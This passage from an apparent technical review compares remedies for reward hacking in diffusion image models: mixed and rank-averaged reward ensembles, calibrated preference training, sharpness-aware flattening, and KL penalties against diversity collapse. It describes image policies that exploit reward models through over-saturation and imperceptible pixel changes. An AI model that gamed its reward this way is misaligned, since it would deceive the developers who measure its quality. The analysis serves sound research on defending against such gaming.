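| HPS and object detector | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| Both, plus the artifact reward | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

The mixture beat each of its members at both sizes. It improved the larger model even though HPS alone made that model worse than before training and the detector alone left its performance unchanged. But the mixture's pictures were still over-saturated and structurally flawed. T2I-R1, a published model trained on these two rewards and two others, scored 0.392 overall at the smaller size and 0.516 at the larger. Its training method differs in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the two extra rewards seem to have added little. The artifact reward raised realism more than the mixture did, because it measures something that neither HPS nor the detector measures.

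All of these scores come from a language model. The study's human annotators labelled the 202 pairs but did not compare the trained policies.

### Nine reward models and one inpainting policy

Shen and colleagues' ensemble avoids the problem of units by averaging ranks instead of scores. Each of the nine reward models ranks the 16 candidates for a masked picture. The candidate with the best average rank becomes the preferred picture in a DPO pair, and the one with the worst becomes the rejected picture. However extreme its scores, a single reward model can change a candidate's average rank by at most 15/9, or about 1.7 places, by moving it from last place to first. The nine models score the candidates once, before training, so the ensemble adds no computation to policy training.

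GPT-4's scores on the two benchmarks give the ensemble modest support.

| Reward for choosing pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble of nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The best single reward model slightly beat the ensemble in every column, but the best one was PickScore for one inpainting model and HPSv2 for the other. A developer who doesn't know which reward model suits the policy can avoid a bad choice by using the ensemble. That benefit is limited here, because PickScore alone did equally well, averaging 73.4 over the four columns compared with the ensemble's 73.3.

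For BrushNet, the researchers also report that the ensemble came first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations by public reward models. This is weak evidence because those models are either in the ensemble or closely related to its members.

The case for the ensemble is stronger under heavier optimisation. Shen and colleagues increased the number of candidates per picture, which widens the gap between the best and the worst, and separately increased the number of pairs used for training. The reward models did not change, so this tests more policy training, not more human preference data. When HPSv2 chose the pairs, scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor all improved as training increased, but GPT-4's score fell markedly in the later stages. When the ensemble chose the pairs, GPT-4's scores held up, and the final results were better than with either single reward model.

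The three reward models used as checks also failed to detect the decline, which matters as much as HPSv2's failure. They came from other groups and were trained on other data, yet a developer who had used them to monitor the run would have seen steady progress.

GPT-4 is not a neutral judge either. Shen and colleagues asked volunteers to judge 500 pairs of inpainted pictures, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 86%, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. With 500 pairs, a 4-point lead is only just larger than chance would explain. In a separate study, 30 volunteers compared the ensemble-trained models with other published inpainting models. The version built on FLUX.1 Fill beat HD-Painter, one of the strongest, in 62% of comparisons and lost in 15%. But the claim that the ensemble resists reward hacking better than HPSv2 or PickScore rests on GPT-4's judgements, because nobody asked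 people to compare the ensemble with a single reward model.

Yuan and colleagues were less optimistic in the 2026 extension. They concluded that the ensemble still suffered from reward hacking, because it did well under the public reward models but lost to a more carefully calibrated version under GPT-4. Their measurements of brightness and colour support this. For BrushNet, GPT-4 rated the colours at 81.3 after training with HPSv2, 70.6 with PickScore and 78.5 with the ensemble. The ensemble's score is about three quarters of the way from PickScore's to HPSv2's, and the figures for brightness and composition are similar. An average of nine models can end up close to one extreme if most of them lean that way.

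The researchers tried three ways of improving the ensemble. The simplest was to remove VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, because it had been a poor guide in the first study. GPT-4's score on BrushBench rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 89.0 for FLUX.1 Fill. These figures are higher than those in the table because the researchers had also tuned the training settings. Weighting each reward model by its earlier GPT-4 score gave 83.5 and 89.2, but that gain is hard to trust because GPT-4's scores were used both to set the weights and to measure the result.

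The third way changes what the policy learns from a pair. DPO uses only which picture is better, while the calibrated version also trains the policy to reproduce how much better it is. An earlier method, CaPO, measured a candidate's quality under each reward model by averaging σ(difference in scores) over the other candidates. In the example of the apple and the deer, the difference is 0.019 for PickScore and 0.653 for ImageReward, which gives 0.505 for the picture PickScore favours and 0.658 for the one ImageReward favours, so ImageReward would still dominate. Yuan and colleagues replaced σ with 1 for each candidate the picture outscores and 0 for each one it doesn't, which gives every reward model equal weight.

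This produced GPT-4 scores of 83.7 and 88.5. The gain for BrushNet is within the variation between repeated evaluations, and the gain for FLUX.1 Fill is smaller than the gain from dropping VQAScore. Yuan and colleagues also found that the new method amplified biases the reward models shared. To offset this, they gave more weight to two members that measure how well an image matches its text and were trained on captions rather than human preferences. Equal weighting helps when one member is wrong, but here most members were biased, so the developers had to judge which ones to trust.

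### Flattening a single reward model

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, proposed a remedy that needs only one reward model. It applies to methods that calculate how each pixel affects the score and use this gradient to train the image model directly. These methods are efficient but can introduce tiny changes to a picture that raise the score without making it look better, much as adversarial attacks alter an image imperceptibly to fool a classifier.

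Kim and Sim replace the score of a picture with the lowest score among all pictures within a small distance ρ of it. Finding that minimum exactly would take too long, so they take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest and use the score there. If g is the length of the gradient, the flattened score is approximately

r(x) − ρ × g.

Suppose two pictures both score 1.0, one with g = 0.5 and the other with g = 4. With ρ at 0.1, their flattened scores are 0.95 and 0.60. The second picture loses much more because its score depends on fine details that a small change would undo. Flattening is a little like taking the minimum of an ensemble, but over neighbouring pictures instead of reward models. The method also makes a similar worst-case change to the image model's weights and trains on the result.

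As evidence, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2 and tracked the sharpness of the score, meaning how far it drops within the distance ρ. Pictures scored lower on other reward models when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Both quantities may change as training goes on, which would produce a correlation even if sharpness had no influence on quality. The test also uses PickScore and ImageReward in place of human ratings, and both kept rising in the inpainting experiment while quality as judged by GPT-4 declined under HPSv2.

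Flattening should be most useful against exploits that depend on small pixel details. It can do much less about saturated colours or photographic style, because every picture close to an over-saturated one is over-saturated too, and the reward model scores all of them highly. A mixture with PickScore could counter the preference for vivid colours, but not a flaw that both reward models fail to penalise. Since the two remedies target different errors, a developer could flatten each member of a mixture, though this would require extra gradient calculations for every member.

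If a policy is trained to maximise expected score with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, its best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring picture for each prompt every time, even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose the prompt is "a dog", and a good picture of a terrier scores 1.00 while a good picture of a spaniel scores 0.99. The ideal unpenalised policy draws the terrier for everyone, although a user who asked for several pictures would want some variety. More preference data or an ensemble may change which picture scores highest, but the ideal policy would still produce only that picture.

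The KL penalty prevents this collapse if its weight, β, is large enough. If the starting policy draws both dogs equally often, the ideal penalised policy draws the terrier e^(0.01/β) times as often as the other dog. The terrier then appears in 52% of pictures when β is 0.1 and in more than 99.99% when β is 0.001. Comparing single pictures doesn't reveal the loss of variety, because each terrier looks fine. A developer has to generate a few dozen pictures for the same prompt at several points in training and look at them side by side.
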